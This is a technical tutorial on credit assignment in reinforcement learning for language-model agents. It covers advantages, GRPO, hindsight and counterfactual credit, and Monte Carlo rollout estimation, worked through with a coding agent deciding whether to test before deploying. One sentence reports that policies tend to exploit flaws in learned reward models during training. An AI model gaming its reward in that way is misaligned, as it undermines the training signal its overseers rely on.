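# Forward-Looking and Historical Reward Attribution in Reinforcement Learning: Estimating an Action's Value by Monte Carlo Rollouts

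## Credit assignment: the problem and the basic quantities

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it act, scoring the results, and making the actions that lead to high scores, or rewards, more likely. In many tasks, the agent takes a long series of actions and receives only one reward, at the end. A coding agent, for example, may be rewarded only for whether its finished program passes its tests. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action contributed to that reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. The survey attributes part of the difficulty to late and noisy feedback, which can make a success caused by an informed decision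 look exactly like one that came by chance.

Language models have lengthened the sequences over which credit must be assigned. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a model writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) to solve an easy school problem and sometimes more than 30,000 for a hard competition problem. Agents that browse the web or write software take from ten to more than a hundred turns. In one software-engineering setup, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task and were evaluated only once, at the end.

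There are two broad ways to assign credit to an action. One uses the reward that followed the action in the episode that took place. The other uses the average reward over all the futures that could have followed the action. Both use the same few quantities.

### Trajectories, states and policies

A trajectory is one complete episode. The agent starts in a state $s_0$, takes an action $a_0$, receives a reward $r_0$ (often zero), arrives in a new state $s_1$, and so on until the last step $T$:

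$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, r_0,\; s_1, a_1, r_1,\; \dots,\; s_T, a_T, r_T)$$

The history $h_t$ is everything that happened in the trajectory before the action $a_t$. The state $s_t$ is all the information that determines how the future can unfold. For a model that only writes text, the two are nearly the same. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action as the next token. The next state is the old one with that token appended, so all the randomness comes from the model's sampling.

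Once an agent uses tools, its history may not capture the full state. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines a search agent's state as the user's query plus all earlier thoughts, actions and observations, which is strictly speaking a history. A nearly full disk, or a database row that another process has just changed, can determine the outcome without appearing in the transcript. Pignatelli and colleagues class such tasks as partially observable, because the agent sees only some transformation of the true state and has to act on its history instead. The natural unit of action also grows from one token to a whole turn, which consists of the model's reasoning and the tool call it makes.

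A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, assigns a probability to each action $a$ in each state $s$. Here the policy is the language model, and training adjusts its parameters, $\theta$.

The return $G_t$ is the total reward from moment $t$ to the end of the trajectory:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k$$

Textbook formulas usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor. Yang and colleagues note that language-model training commonly sets this factor to 1, which removes it.

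An outcome reward is a single reward at the end of the trajectory, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The return is then the same from every step of the episode, so if the episode succeeds, its best and worst actions both have a return of 1.

### Values and advantages

To separate them one needs expectations, that is, averages over all the ways an episode could continue. Three definitions do most of the work (the subscript $\tau \sim \pi$ means that the average runs over the trajectories that the policy $\pi$ generates):

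$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[\,G_t \;\big|\; s_t = s\,\big]$$

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[\,G_t \;\big|\; s_t = s,\; a_t = a\,\big]$$

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

The state value $V$ is the expected return when the agent follows the policy $\pi$ from a given state. The action value $Q$ is the expected return when the agent takes a particular action in that state and then follows $\pi$. The advantage $A = Q - V$ measures how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that state. All three quantities depend on $\pi$, because the same action can be worth a lot if a good policy follows it and very little if a poor one does.

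Suppose a coding agent has just finished a change to a web service and can either run the tests first or deploy at once. Its policy picks each option with probability 0.5. The reward is 1 if the deployed service works and 0 if it breaks. If the agent tests first, it fixes any problems it finds before deploying, and the service works with probability 0.8. If it deploys at once, the service works with probability 0.3.

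| Action | Probability under the policy | Q | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test first | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.25 |
| Deploy at once | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.25 |

The state value is the average of the two action values, weighted by the policy, so $V = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.55$. Subtracting $V$ from each action value gives the advantages in the last column.

Those advantages are relative to the agent's current policy. If training leads the agent to test nine times out of ten and the success rates stay the same, $V$ rises to 0.75, the advantage of testing falls to +0.05, and that of deploying at once falls to −0.45. Testing is as useful as before, but its advantage is smaller because the agent now usually tests.

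An action can also have zero advantage in a successful episode. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a small task in which only the first action affects the outcome. In a successful episode, every later action is followed by a return of 1, but its advantage is zero because any alternative would have led to the same return.

### Where credit enters training

Policy-gradient methods, the family that dominates language-model training, improve a policy by nudging its parameters in the direction that raises the expected return. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, write that direction in a general form:

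$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

To estimate the policy gradient, we run the policy for many episodes. For each action taken, the term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ gives the change in the parameters that would make that action more likely in that state. We multiply this term by a number, $\Psi_t$, sum the products over each episode, and average the sums over all episodes. The number $\Psi_t$ is the action's credit. A positive value makes the action more likely, and a negative value makes it less likely. *DRACO* (2026) spells out that, in language models, a token with zero credit adds nothing to the update.

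Schulman and colleagues list several quantities that can fill that slot, including the total reward of the trajectory, the reward after the action, $Q$ and $A$. They all produce the same direction on average, but individual estimates scatter around it more widely for some than for others. The advantage $A$ comes close to the least scatter possible.

The difference can be large, as in the coding agent example. If the agent's policy has one parameter, $\theta$, currently 0, and the probability of testing is $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the gradient term is +0.5 when the agent tests and −0.5 when it deploys immediately. With the advantage as credit, an episode contributes $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$ if the agent tests and $(-0.25) \times (-0.5) = 0.125$ if it deploys immediately, so every episode moves the agent towards testing by the same amount.

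With the total reward as credit, a success after testing contributes +0.5, a success after immediate deployment contributes −0.5, and a failure contributes nothing. These cases have probabilities of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.45, so the average is again $0.5 \times 0.40 - 0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.125$. But 15% of the episodes update the policy in the wrong direction, and 45% do not change it.

Knowing the advantage of each action would solve the credit assignment problem. The success rates in the example are assumed, but in real training only outcomes are visible, so the advantage has to be estimated.

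### Outcome rewards, critics and group baselines

Outcome rewards are popular because a computer can often check the outcome. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model to reason using such rewards. Its final answers in mathematics earned 1 or 0 when compared with reference answers, and its code was run against test cases. Another reward covered the format of the response. The company avoided learned reward models for these reasoning tasks because it had found that a policy tends to exploit flaws in the reward model during large-scale training.

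A critic is a learned model that predicts $V$ for a state without sampling any continuations. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains one alongside the policy. This takes a lot of memory and compute, since the critic is usually about as large as the policy, and the prediction is hard to learn. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that the reward usually arrives only at the last token, while the critic has to be accurate at every token. DeepSeek-AI adds that a model reasoning at length often revises or contradicts its earlier steps, so a partial answer is a poor predictor of the final result.

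One of the company's comparisons suggests how much the critic's errors can matter. PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how heavily credit relies on the critic's predictions for later states instead of the rewards received. At the common value of 0.95, PPO did considerably worse on a mathematics benchmark than a method with no critic. At 1.0, where the credit is the observed return minus the critic's prediction for the current state, it did almost as well.

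The method with no critic was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Every token of answer $i$ then receives the credit $\hat{A}_i$. If four of eight attempts by the coding agent succeed, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every token of a successful attempt gets +1 and every token of a failed one gets −1. The group mean estimates $V$ only at the prompt, so GRPO cannot detect when $V$ falls halfway through an episode.

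Uniform credit gives every token in a response the same advantage, but the update can still change each token's probability by a different amount. The gradient term differs from token to token, and so can the limits that GRPO places on how far a single update may move a token's probability.

Despite uniform credit, the reasoning model that DeepSeek-AI trained with GRPO improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The total reward is a valid choice for $\Psi_t$, so, apart from the rescaling, uniform credit gives the right gradient direction on average. A harmful action sometimes gets credit for a success, but over many episodes it receives less credit than its alternatives in the same state. The number of episodes this takes grows with their length. Zhang estimates from a rough scaling argument that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is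 roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than for a single answer, but nobody has measured it in that form.

In *ProCAP*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) call GRPO the de facto method for training agents but identify two weaknesses. First, it reinforces harmful turns in successful episodes and penalizes useful turns in failed ones. Second, when all the attempts in a group get the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so the credit is zero and the agent learns nothing from the outcomes. For example, an agent that succeeds at a task one time in twenty will fail all eight attempts in a group about two thirds of the time.

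Ties of this sort are common early in training. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, with eight attempts per task. In the first round, every attempt failed on 9 of 16 ALFWorld tasks and on 14 of 16 WebShop tasks. When they added a separate score for each step to GRPO's credit, success on ALFWorld rose from 66.3% to 90.0%. The scores came from another general-purpose model, so some of the gain may reflect that model's knowledge of what counts as progress rather than better distribution of the same reward.

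### One deployment, two questions

Suppose the coding agent's log contains one episode, in which the agent skipped the tests and deployed immediately. The service worked, and the reward was 1.

GRPO would give that deployment positive credit in any group where at least one other attempt failed, even though its advantage is −0.25. Both values are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. GRPO's credit depends on what followed the deployment, a working service and a reward of 1, which is where hindsight methods start. The advantage depends on what anyone could have expected to follow at the moment the agent chose. The log of a single episode doesn't contain that expectation, so the rollout estimator approximates it by sampling continuations from that moment.

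## Credit from what actually happened after an action

The simplest historical credit is the return that followed an action minus a baseline, usually an estimate of the value of the state in which the agent acted:

$$\hat{A}_t = G_t - V(s_t)$$

In the coding-agent example, $V$ is 0.55, so the untested deployment that happened to work gets a credit of 1 − 0.55 = +0.45. This has the wrong sign, because the deployment's true advantage is −0.25.

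Over many deployments the error disappears. Thirty percent of them work and get +0.45, while 70% break the service and get −0.55:

$$0.3 \times 0.45 + 0.7 \times (-0.55) = -0.25$$

This kind of credit is right on average but can be badly wrong for one action. Here it is wrong for every deployment, because it can only be +0.45 or −0.55. The average credit over ten untested deployments still has the wrong sign about 5% of the time.

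Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* that such credit also wastes data. An episode in which the agent tested first gives no direct estimate of the value of deploying immediately.

### Splitting a return into skill and luck

The lucky deployment's credit exceeds its advantage by 0.70, and this gap is the part of the credit due to chance. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, illustrate the idea with two people who buy lottery tickets, one of whom wins. Their choices of numbers were equally good, so the difference in reward came entirely from the draw. Pan and Schölkopf treat the environment's randomness as the moves of a second player, nature, and calculate an advantage for nature's moves as well as for the agent's.

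The derivation takes two steps. Suppose that the only reward, $R$, comes at the end, and set the value of the finished episode to that reward, so that $V(s_{T+1}) = R$. The difference between the reward and the starting value is then the sum of all the changes in value along the way:

$$R - V(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \big[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big]$$

Adding and subtracting $Q(s_t, a_t)$ splits each change in two:

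$$V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) = \underbrace{Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)}_{\text{skill, } A_t} \;+\; \underbrace{V(s_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{luck, } \xi_t}$$

The return is therefore the starting value, plus the advantages of all the agent's actions, plus all the luck:

$$R = V(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T} A_t + \sum_{t=0}^{T} \xi_t$$

The luck term averages zero for any given action, because $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the average value of the states the action can lead to. The action contributes −0.25 to the sum both when the deployment works (1 = 0.55 − 0.25 + 0.70) and when it breaks the service (0 = 0.55 − 0.25 − 0.30).

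Starting the same sum at a later step shows why historical credit is so noisy. The return minus the baseline equals the action's own advantage, plus the luck at that step, plus the advantage and luck of every later step. For the first action of a 100-turn episode, only one of the 200 terms is that action's advantage. The other 199 average zero, but they rarely cancel within a single episode.

For a model that only writes text, the luck terms are zero, because adding a token to a prompt involves no chance. Anything that looks like luck when evaluating one token is the skill, good or bad, of the tokens the model sampled afterwards. Tools introduce real luck, because a request can time out, a web page can change, or an export can fail.

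To separate advantages from luck in logged data, Pan and Schölkopf fit the starting value, the advantages and the luck so that their sum matches the observed returns, constraining luck to average zero over the possible next states. Computing that average requires the probabilities of next states that did not occur, so they also train a model of the environment.

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *FACT*, applied the split between skill and luck to agents that edit videos through many tool calls. An export can fail after a sensible edit, and ordinary credit assignment then penalizes the edit. To measure the skill term, they saved the project workspace at a decision, tried several alternative actions from that point, and let a frozen copy of the policy finish each video. To measure luck, they executed the same action four times and ran three continuations from each resulting workspace.

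Doing that at every step would take too much compute, so the method trains a critic on these branches. Before a tool runs, the critic predicts the tool's response and the changed workspace, then values the prediction. The predicted value minus the value of the current workspace estimates skill. After the tool runs, the value of the real workspace minus the predicted value estimates luck. The method trains the policy only on the skill estimate, which it shrinks where the critic did poorly on held-out branches. It uses the luck estimate for calibration and diagnosis.

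In one edit, for example, the agent could analyze the video, search the footage for relevant segments, or cut it in bulk. When these actions were executed, searching scored 0.31 above the average of the three and bulk cutting scored 0.31 below it. The critic had predicted 0.30 above for searching and 0.14 below for bulk cutting.

Training with FACT produced modest gains. On 337 editing requests, a model with 9 billion parameters scored 2.21 out of 5 after training with FACT, 2.11 after GRPO, and 2.09 with neither. Human editors scored 3.20 on a small subset of the requests. For a model with 4 billion parameters, FACT's lead over the best alternative was only 0.005. On a spreadsheet benchmark, a model trained with FACT solved 32.3% of tasks, and one trained with GRPO solved 29.6%.

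Yan and colleagues also checked the credit estimates against the results of executing alternative actions. For actions with large effects, FACT's critic got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with about three quarters for a critic that predicted $Q$ directly. But the test videos came from only five sources, and the confidence intervals for the paired comparison include zero. In a test with the 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 56.5% and 54.3%, both close to chance. The terms of the decomposition are still hard to estimate, even though the decomposition itself is exact.

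### Judging one episode with the help of many

FACT gets its skill term by executing alternatives. Other methods stay with recorded episodes and look back at them more cleverly.

Return decomposition trains a model to predict an episode's final return from the steps so far, then divides that prediction among the steps. *RUDDER* (2018) introduced the best-known version, which uses a recurrent neural network and credits each step with the change in the predicted return. If the prediction is 0.55 just before the coding agent deploys and 0.30 just after, the deployment gets −0.25, even in an episode that ends well. The prediction falls because many untested deployments in the training data failed. The realized return is used only to train the predictor.

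RUDDER's advantage grows with the delay before the reward. In one of its test tasks, lengthening the delay from 10 to 35 barely changed RUDDER's learning time, but plain averaging of returns took almost five times as long, and Q-learning, a standard method that passes value estimates back one step at a time, took almost six times as long. RUDDER's success depends on its predictor, though. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several later variants, including one that spreads the return evenly over all the steps, giving them uniform credit as GRPO does.

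Harutyunyan and colleagues start from the outcome instead. Given that an episode ended in a certain way, how likely is it that the agent took this action? They call the answer the hindsight probability, $h$. When the outcome is the return, $h(a \mid s, G)$ is the probability that the agent chose $a$ in state $s$, given that the return turned out to be $G$. The advantage is then:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s, G_t)}\right) G_t \;\middle|\; s_t = s,\, a_t = a\right]$$

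In the example, 40% of all episodes test first and succeed, and 15% deploy at once and succeed. Among successes, the share of immediate deployments is therefore 0.15/0.55, or about 0.27, although the agent deploys at once half the time. The lucky deployment gets:

$$\left(1 - \frac{0.5}{0.15/0.55}\right) \times 1 = -0.83$$

A deployment that breaks the service has a return of 0 and gets no credit or blame. The average is 0.3 × (−0.83) + 0.7 × 0 = −0.25, which again equals the true advantage.

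Looking backward is therefore different from using only the realized outcome. Both methods start from the same success, yet one gives the deployment +0.45 and the other −0.83. The difference is due to the figure of 0.27, which comes from many other episodes and reflects that successes usually follow testing.

The −0.83 also doesn't measure the harm that this deployment did. If the reward were 0 for a working service and −1 for a broken one, every advantage would stay the same, but the lucky deployment would get 0 and each failed one −0.36. Only the average, still −0.25, doesn't depend on which of these reward scales we use.

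The formula also requires $h$ to be above zero for every return that the policy can produce. If deploying at once always broke the service, every episode with that action would return 0, and the formula would give the action a credit of 0, although its true advantage would be −0.4. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) note in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that the return-based estimator is biased in many relevant environments.

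Harutyunyan and colleagues also derived a version that conditions on later states. It weights each later reward by $h(a \mid s, s')/\pi(a \mid s)$, where $s'$ is the state in which the reward arrived. If the action made no difference to reaching $s'$, the ratio is 1 and the reward drops out of the advantage. In a small test where only the first action mattered and random rewards followed it, this version performed best. The return-based version did no better than an ordinary policy gradient, because conditioning on the return required modeling the noise in those rewards. In another test, where the identity of the states was hidden, only the return-based version helped.

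Conditioning on states has another weakness, which matters a great deal for language models. If a later state records all earlier actions, the hindsight probability of the action taken is exactly 1 and that of every alternative is 0, so every past action looks essential to reaching the state. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when each sequence of actions leads to its own state, the state-based method reduces to REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method that credits each action with the raw return. This applies to language models because the transcript grows with every token, so each sequence of tokens produces a different transcript.

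Their remedy, counterfactual contribution analysis, conditions on the reward itself, or on a description of whatever produced it. The contribution of an action $a$ to a rewarding outcome $u$ is:

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{P(u \mid s, a)}{P(u \mid s)} - 1$$

For a working service, the coefficient is 0.8/0.55 − 1 = +0.45 for testing first and 0.3/0.55 − 1 = −0.45 for deploying immediately. A successful episode updates both options by these amounts, whichever the agent chose. Since 55% of episodes succeed, the average updates are +0.25 and −0.25. In a task where an agent had to pick up a key long before it reached a door, the method kept performing well as the distance between key and door grew, while the state-based method did worse.

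In practice, the hindsight probabilities have to be learned, and they change whenever the policy does. Schubert (2022) found in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* that a learned state-based model tracked the changing policy poorly. The method clearly beat the baseline on all of his tasks when given perfect hindsight probabilities, so the weakness was in estimating them.

Even perfect probabilities are not always enough for counterfactual contribution analysis to learn quickly. Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, built a 50-step task in which the first action determines a small final reward and every step before that reward gives a random one. The method learned slowly there because it reweights only future rewards, which leaves the credit for immediate rewards noisy. In a simple two-action test, reweighting immediate rewards as well cut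 the variance of the gradient estimate from 5.99 to 0.11. Ramesh and colleagues still recommend an ordinary critic when informative feedback follows soon after an action.

### Hindsight for language agents

A language model can compute the likelihood of any text in any context, so *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) uses the policy itself to approximate the hindsight probability instead of training a separate model. After an episode ends, the policy computes the likelihood of each action it took, without generating any new text, first in the original context and then in a prompt that replaces the task with an instruction to reach the exact final observation. The ratio of the second likelihood to the first is above 1 if knowing the outcome makes the action more plausible.

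RELACE divides each ratio by the average for the episode, limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2, and multiplies the discounted reward by it. It then compares these weighted rewards among actions the agent took from nearly identical observations in different attempts at the same task. This comparison gives each action a local credit, which RELACE adds to the usual GRPO credit.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RELACE reached 96.4% success on the household tasks of ALFWorld and 79.4% on the shopping tasks of WebShop. GRPO reached 77.9% and 71.4%, and GiGPO, which compares actions from matching states without hindsight weights, reached 90.9% and 73.8%. Scoring the actions a second time took about 8% of the training time.

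It is less clear how much of this gain comes from hindsight. Chakrabarti and Indurthi took the baseline results from other papers and used a discount factor of 0.6, compared with GiGPO's 0.95. Ten steps before the end of an episode, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.006 with their discount factor and 0.60 with GiGPO's, so some of the gain may come from a stronger preference for short solutions. The ablation is more informative. Using the hindsight likelihood alone, without dividing by the original likelihood, gave 75.8% on WebShop, 3.7 points below the full method. This supports using the ratio, although the full method's results had a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

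Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe their weights as "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution". They add that the exact hindsight formula does not make their estimate unbiased, because the likelihoods only stand in for the true hindsight probabilities.

RELACE is far from estimating an advantage. For example, it sets every negative local credit to zero in successful episodes, to protect useful actions from noise. The lucky deployment would therefore keep the full positive credit that GRPO gives it, even if the hindsight comparison counted strongly against it, whereas the exact formula would give it −0.83.

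### Whether this action caused this outcome

Realized returns, return decomposition and exact hindsight credit are all used to estimate averages over many episodes. Someone looking at a single episode may instead want to know whether a particular action caused its outcome. To answer that, they have to imagine the same episode with a different action but the same chance events.

Success rates alone cannot show whether skipping the tests changed the outcome. Suppose the untested deployment worked because traffic was light that day. If an untested service survives the lightest 30% of days and a tested one the lightest 80%, the tested service would have worked too, and skipping the tests made no difference. If testing would instead have delayed the release to another day with independent conditions, the tested service would have failed with probability 0.2. Other causal models with the same success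 rates give a probability as high as 0.67.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) turn this kind of question into a training method in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*. They replay a recorded episode with some actions replaced by ones drawn from a baseline policy, and measure how much the return changes. When several actions matter, they divide the change in return among those actions using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages each action's effect over all combinations of other actions that might also change.

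The replay assumes that chance produces the same result as long as the replayed state and action match the recorded ones. Once either differs, the simulator draws a new result. Li and colleagues point out that any environment can be represented this way without changing its optimal policy, so the assumption is harmless in training. But for the same reason, we cannot tell from the environment's observed behavior whether the assumption gives the right causal model for a particular event.

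The table applies both traffic models to the coding agent. The alternative action comes from the agent's own policy, so half the time the agent again deploys immediately and gets the same result.

| Credit for deploying at once | Service works (30%) | Service breaks (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return minus baseline | +0.45 | −0.55 | −0.25 |
| Return-based hindsight | −0.83 | 0 | −0.25 |
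| Counterfactual, fresh conditions after a change | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.25 |
| Counterfactual, same traffic | 0 | −0.36 | −0.25 |

Any of these would push the policy in the right direction over enough episodes. They differ only in how they treat individual deployments, which are what questions about cause concern.

Li and colleagues compared their method with older ones on a task where the first action leads either to a branch where a later choice decides the reward or to one where a coin flip does. Only the advantage and their method gave zero credit to the last action on the coin-flip branch, where it doesn't affect the reward. Only their method gave the first action more credit on the choice branch than on the coin-flip branch. The first action's advantage is zero on both because they succeed equally often, half the time, under the random policy used in this test.

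Holding chance events fixed also helps training, since shared noise cancels when one return is subtracted from the other. In a 100-step version of the task without added noise, several older methods matched or beat the counterfactual method. With heavy noise on every reward, the counterfactual method outperformed all of them. However, it requires extra simulation. On a harder task that needed 16 replays per episode, it learned from fewer episodes but needed no less simulation overall.

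An action's credit also depends on what the action is compared with. Li and colleagues analyzed a 13-step solution to a small puzzle in which an agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. Nearly every step received similar credit when compared with random behavior. But when the comparison was a policy that already walked towards the goal but ignored walls, the steps after the door received almost none, because that policy would have taken them anyway.

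Incident reviews need this kind of historical answer. If an untested deployment takes a service down, the engineers and anyone deciding who should pay for the outage want to know whether testing would have prevented it. They cannot learn this from the advantage of −0.25, because it is the same for every untested deployment, including those that worked.

Here the success rates do give a lower bound on the probability that testing first would have prevented the outage. Testing first works 80% of the time and deploying at once works 30% of the time, so both would work on at most 30% of occasions. Only testing first would therefore work on at least 50% of occasions. Since deploying at once fails 70% of the time, the probability that testing would have prevented the outage is at least 50/70, or about 71%.

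The log can narrow this much further. If it shows that the service crashed on a bug the test suite covers, testing would almost certainly have prevented the outage, but if the data center lost power, testing would have made no difference. Neither finding changes how good the decision was when the agent made it, because the agent could not have known which would happen.

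## Credit from sampled futures: the Monte Carlo estimator

The value of a decision when the agent made it depends on all the futures that were still possible. If the agent works in software, we can often return to that moment, sample some of those futures and average their rewards. Estimating an average from random samples is called Monte Carlo estimation, and each sampled future is called a rollout.

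### The procedure

To estimate the value of an action $a$ in a state $s$:

1. Choose the decision to evaluate. For a language-model agent, this is usually a whole turn, with its reasoning and its tool call.
2. Restore the moment just before the decision, including the transcript and anything outside it that affects what happens next, such as files and databases.
3. Force the action. Instead of letting the agent choose, insert $a$ and execute it.
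4. Let a continuation policy, $\mu$, act until the episode ends or reaches a fixed horizon.
5. Score the result with the task's reward.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are $K$ scores, and average them.

If $G^{(k)}$ is the return of rollout $k$, the estimated action value is:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} G^{(k)} \qquad \text{(start in } s\text{, force } a\text{, then follow } \mu)$$

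To estimate the state value, we leave out step 3, so that the agent's policy $\pi$ picks the first action as well:

$$\hat{V}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} G^{(k)} \qquad \text{(start in } s\text{, sample } a \text{ from } \pi\text{, then follow } \mu)$$

When there are only a few possible actions, we can instead estimate $Q$ for each and weight the estimates by the policy's probabilities.

For the coding agent, the restored state includes the finished change, the web service and its data. The rollouts should deploy to a copy of the service, since most of those that skip testing will break it. Suppose 31 of 100 rollouts that deploy at once succeed, and 79 of 100 that test first. The estimated action values are 0.31 and 0.79, and the estimated state value is their average, 0.55. The estimated advantage of deploying at once is then −0.24, close to the true −0.25.

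Each rollout has to execute the action again. If we saved the state after the lucky deployment had gone through and started the rollouts there, they would all succeed, and the credit would again be the historical +0.45. In Pan and Schölkopf's decomposition, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ includes the luck of that step, which $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$ leaves out. The two are equal for a model that only writes text, because its action fully determines the next state.

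### The average action or a named alternative

One common form of credit is the value after the step minus the value before it, which estimates the advantage:

$$\hat{A}(s,a) = \hat{Q}(s,a) - \hat{V}(s)$$

Another is the value of the chosen action minus the value of a named alternative, $b$:

$$\hat{\Delta}(s,a,b) = \hat{Q}(s,a) - \hat{Q}(s,b)$$

With the true values, the first formula gives deploying at once a credit of 0.3 − 0.55 = −0.25, which is the change in the chance of success compared with the agent's usual behavior. Comparing it with testing first gives 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. An engineer deciding whether to make tests compulsory needs the second figure, because it measures how much was lost by not testing.

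The advantage depends on the policy, so it can differ much more from the direct comparison with testing. If the agent tested only one time in ten, the advantage of deploying at once would shrink to −0.05, but the comparison with testing would still give −0.5. An advantage near zero can therefore mean either that the action hardly matters or that it is a bad action the agent nearly always takes.

For training, either form works if the alternative stays the same whichever action the agent took. With testing first as the fixed alternative, testing gets a credit of 0 and deploying at once gets −0.5. In the one-parameter policy from the first section, where the gradient term is +0.5 for testing and −0.5 for deploying, the average update is:

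$$0.5 \times 0 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times (-0.5) \times (-0.5) = 0.125$$

This average update is the same as with the advantage, because subtracting the same number from the credit of every action in a state leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Comparing each action with the best of the others doesn't subtract the same number from every action. Testing would get +0.5 and deploying −0.5, and the average update would double to 0.25. With three or more actions, the direction of the average update could also change.

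### Proof that the average is unbiased

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions equals the quantity it is meant to estimate. Each rollout starts in $s$, takes $a$ and then follows $\mu$, so by definition its expected return is $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, which gives:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{Q}(s,a)\big] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[G^{(k)}\big] = \frac{1}{K}\cdot K \cdot Q^{\mu}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a)$$

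The result holds for any $K$. A single rollout of the untested deployment returns 0 or 1, but many such estimates average about 0.3.

The proof assumes that every rollout starts in $s$. If the original server had a nearly full disk and the restored copy has an empty one, the average converges to the value of deploying to a server with an empty disk.

The estimator also assumes that the intended policy completes the rollouts. If a stronger model completes them instead, the estimate is unbiased for the action's value when that model continues, which may differ from its value when the agent in training continues.

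The score must be correct too. Suppose the check at the end passes every working service but also passes 20% of broken ones. The estimates then converge to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 for deploying at once and 0.84 for testing first, so the gap between them narrows from 0.5 to 0.4. More rollouts make the estimates more precise, but they don't correct this kind of error, or one in the state or the continuation policy.

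The last assumption is that the samples are independent. The equation above would hold without it, but ten copies of one rollout contain no more information than one, so the error would not shrink as $K$ grew. Dependence can also alter the starting state, for example when one rollout leaves behind a file that the next one reads.

The number of rollouts must not depend on their results, either. Suppose someone tries the untested deployment once, stops if it works, and otherwise tries once more and averages the two results. The estimate is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0.5 with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so on average it is 0.405 instead of the true value of 0.3.

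### A realized return is a single rollout

The logged episode is itself a rollout. The agent was in state $s_t$, took action $a_t$ and followed its own policy to the end, so the realized return $G_t$ is the estimate $\hat{Q}(s_t,a_t)$ with $K = 1$.

For this reason, realized returns and averages of many rollouts give the same expected policy gradient. Once the state and action are given, the gradient term is a constant, and averaging over the possible continuations replaces the estimated value with the true one:

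$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{Q}(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big]$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $K$, and subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the action changes neither side. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025), which uses rollouts to train models on mathematics, likewise notes that its gradient is unbiased for any $K$ of at least 1. But the continuations must come from the policy being trained.

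Averaging more rollouts from the same decision point reduces the scatter in the estimate. Averaging as many realized returns would work just as well, but the agent would have to face the same decision many times, and a language-model agent almost never produces the same long transcript twice.

We can safely count the logged outcome as one of the $K$ samples only if it played no part in choosing the episode. If we review only successful deployments, the recorded return is always 1. Adding nine fresh rollouts to it gives an average estimate of (1 + 9 × 0.3)/10 = 0.37 instead of 0.3.

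### From backgammon to policy gradients

Rollouts first succeeded in backgammon. Galperin (1994) described them in a talk as a way to use parallel supercomputers, and Tesauro and Galperin (1996) reported the results in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*. For each legal move, their program played the game to the end many times with new dice rolls, using a fixed base player for both sides. It then made the move with the highest average score.

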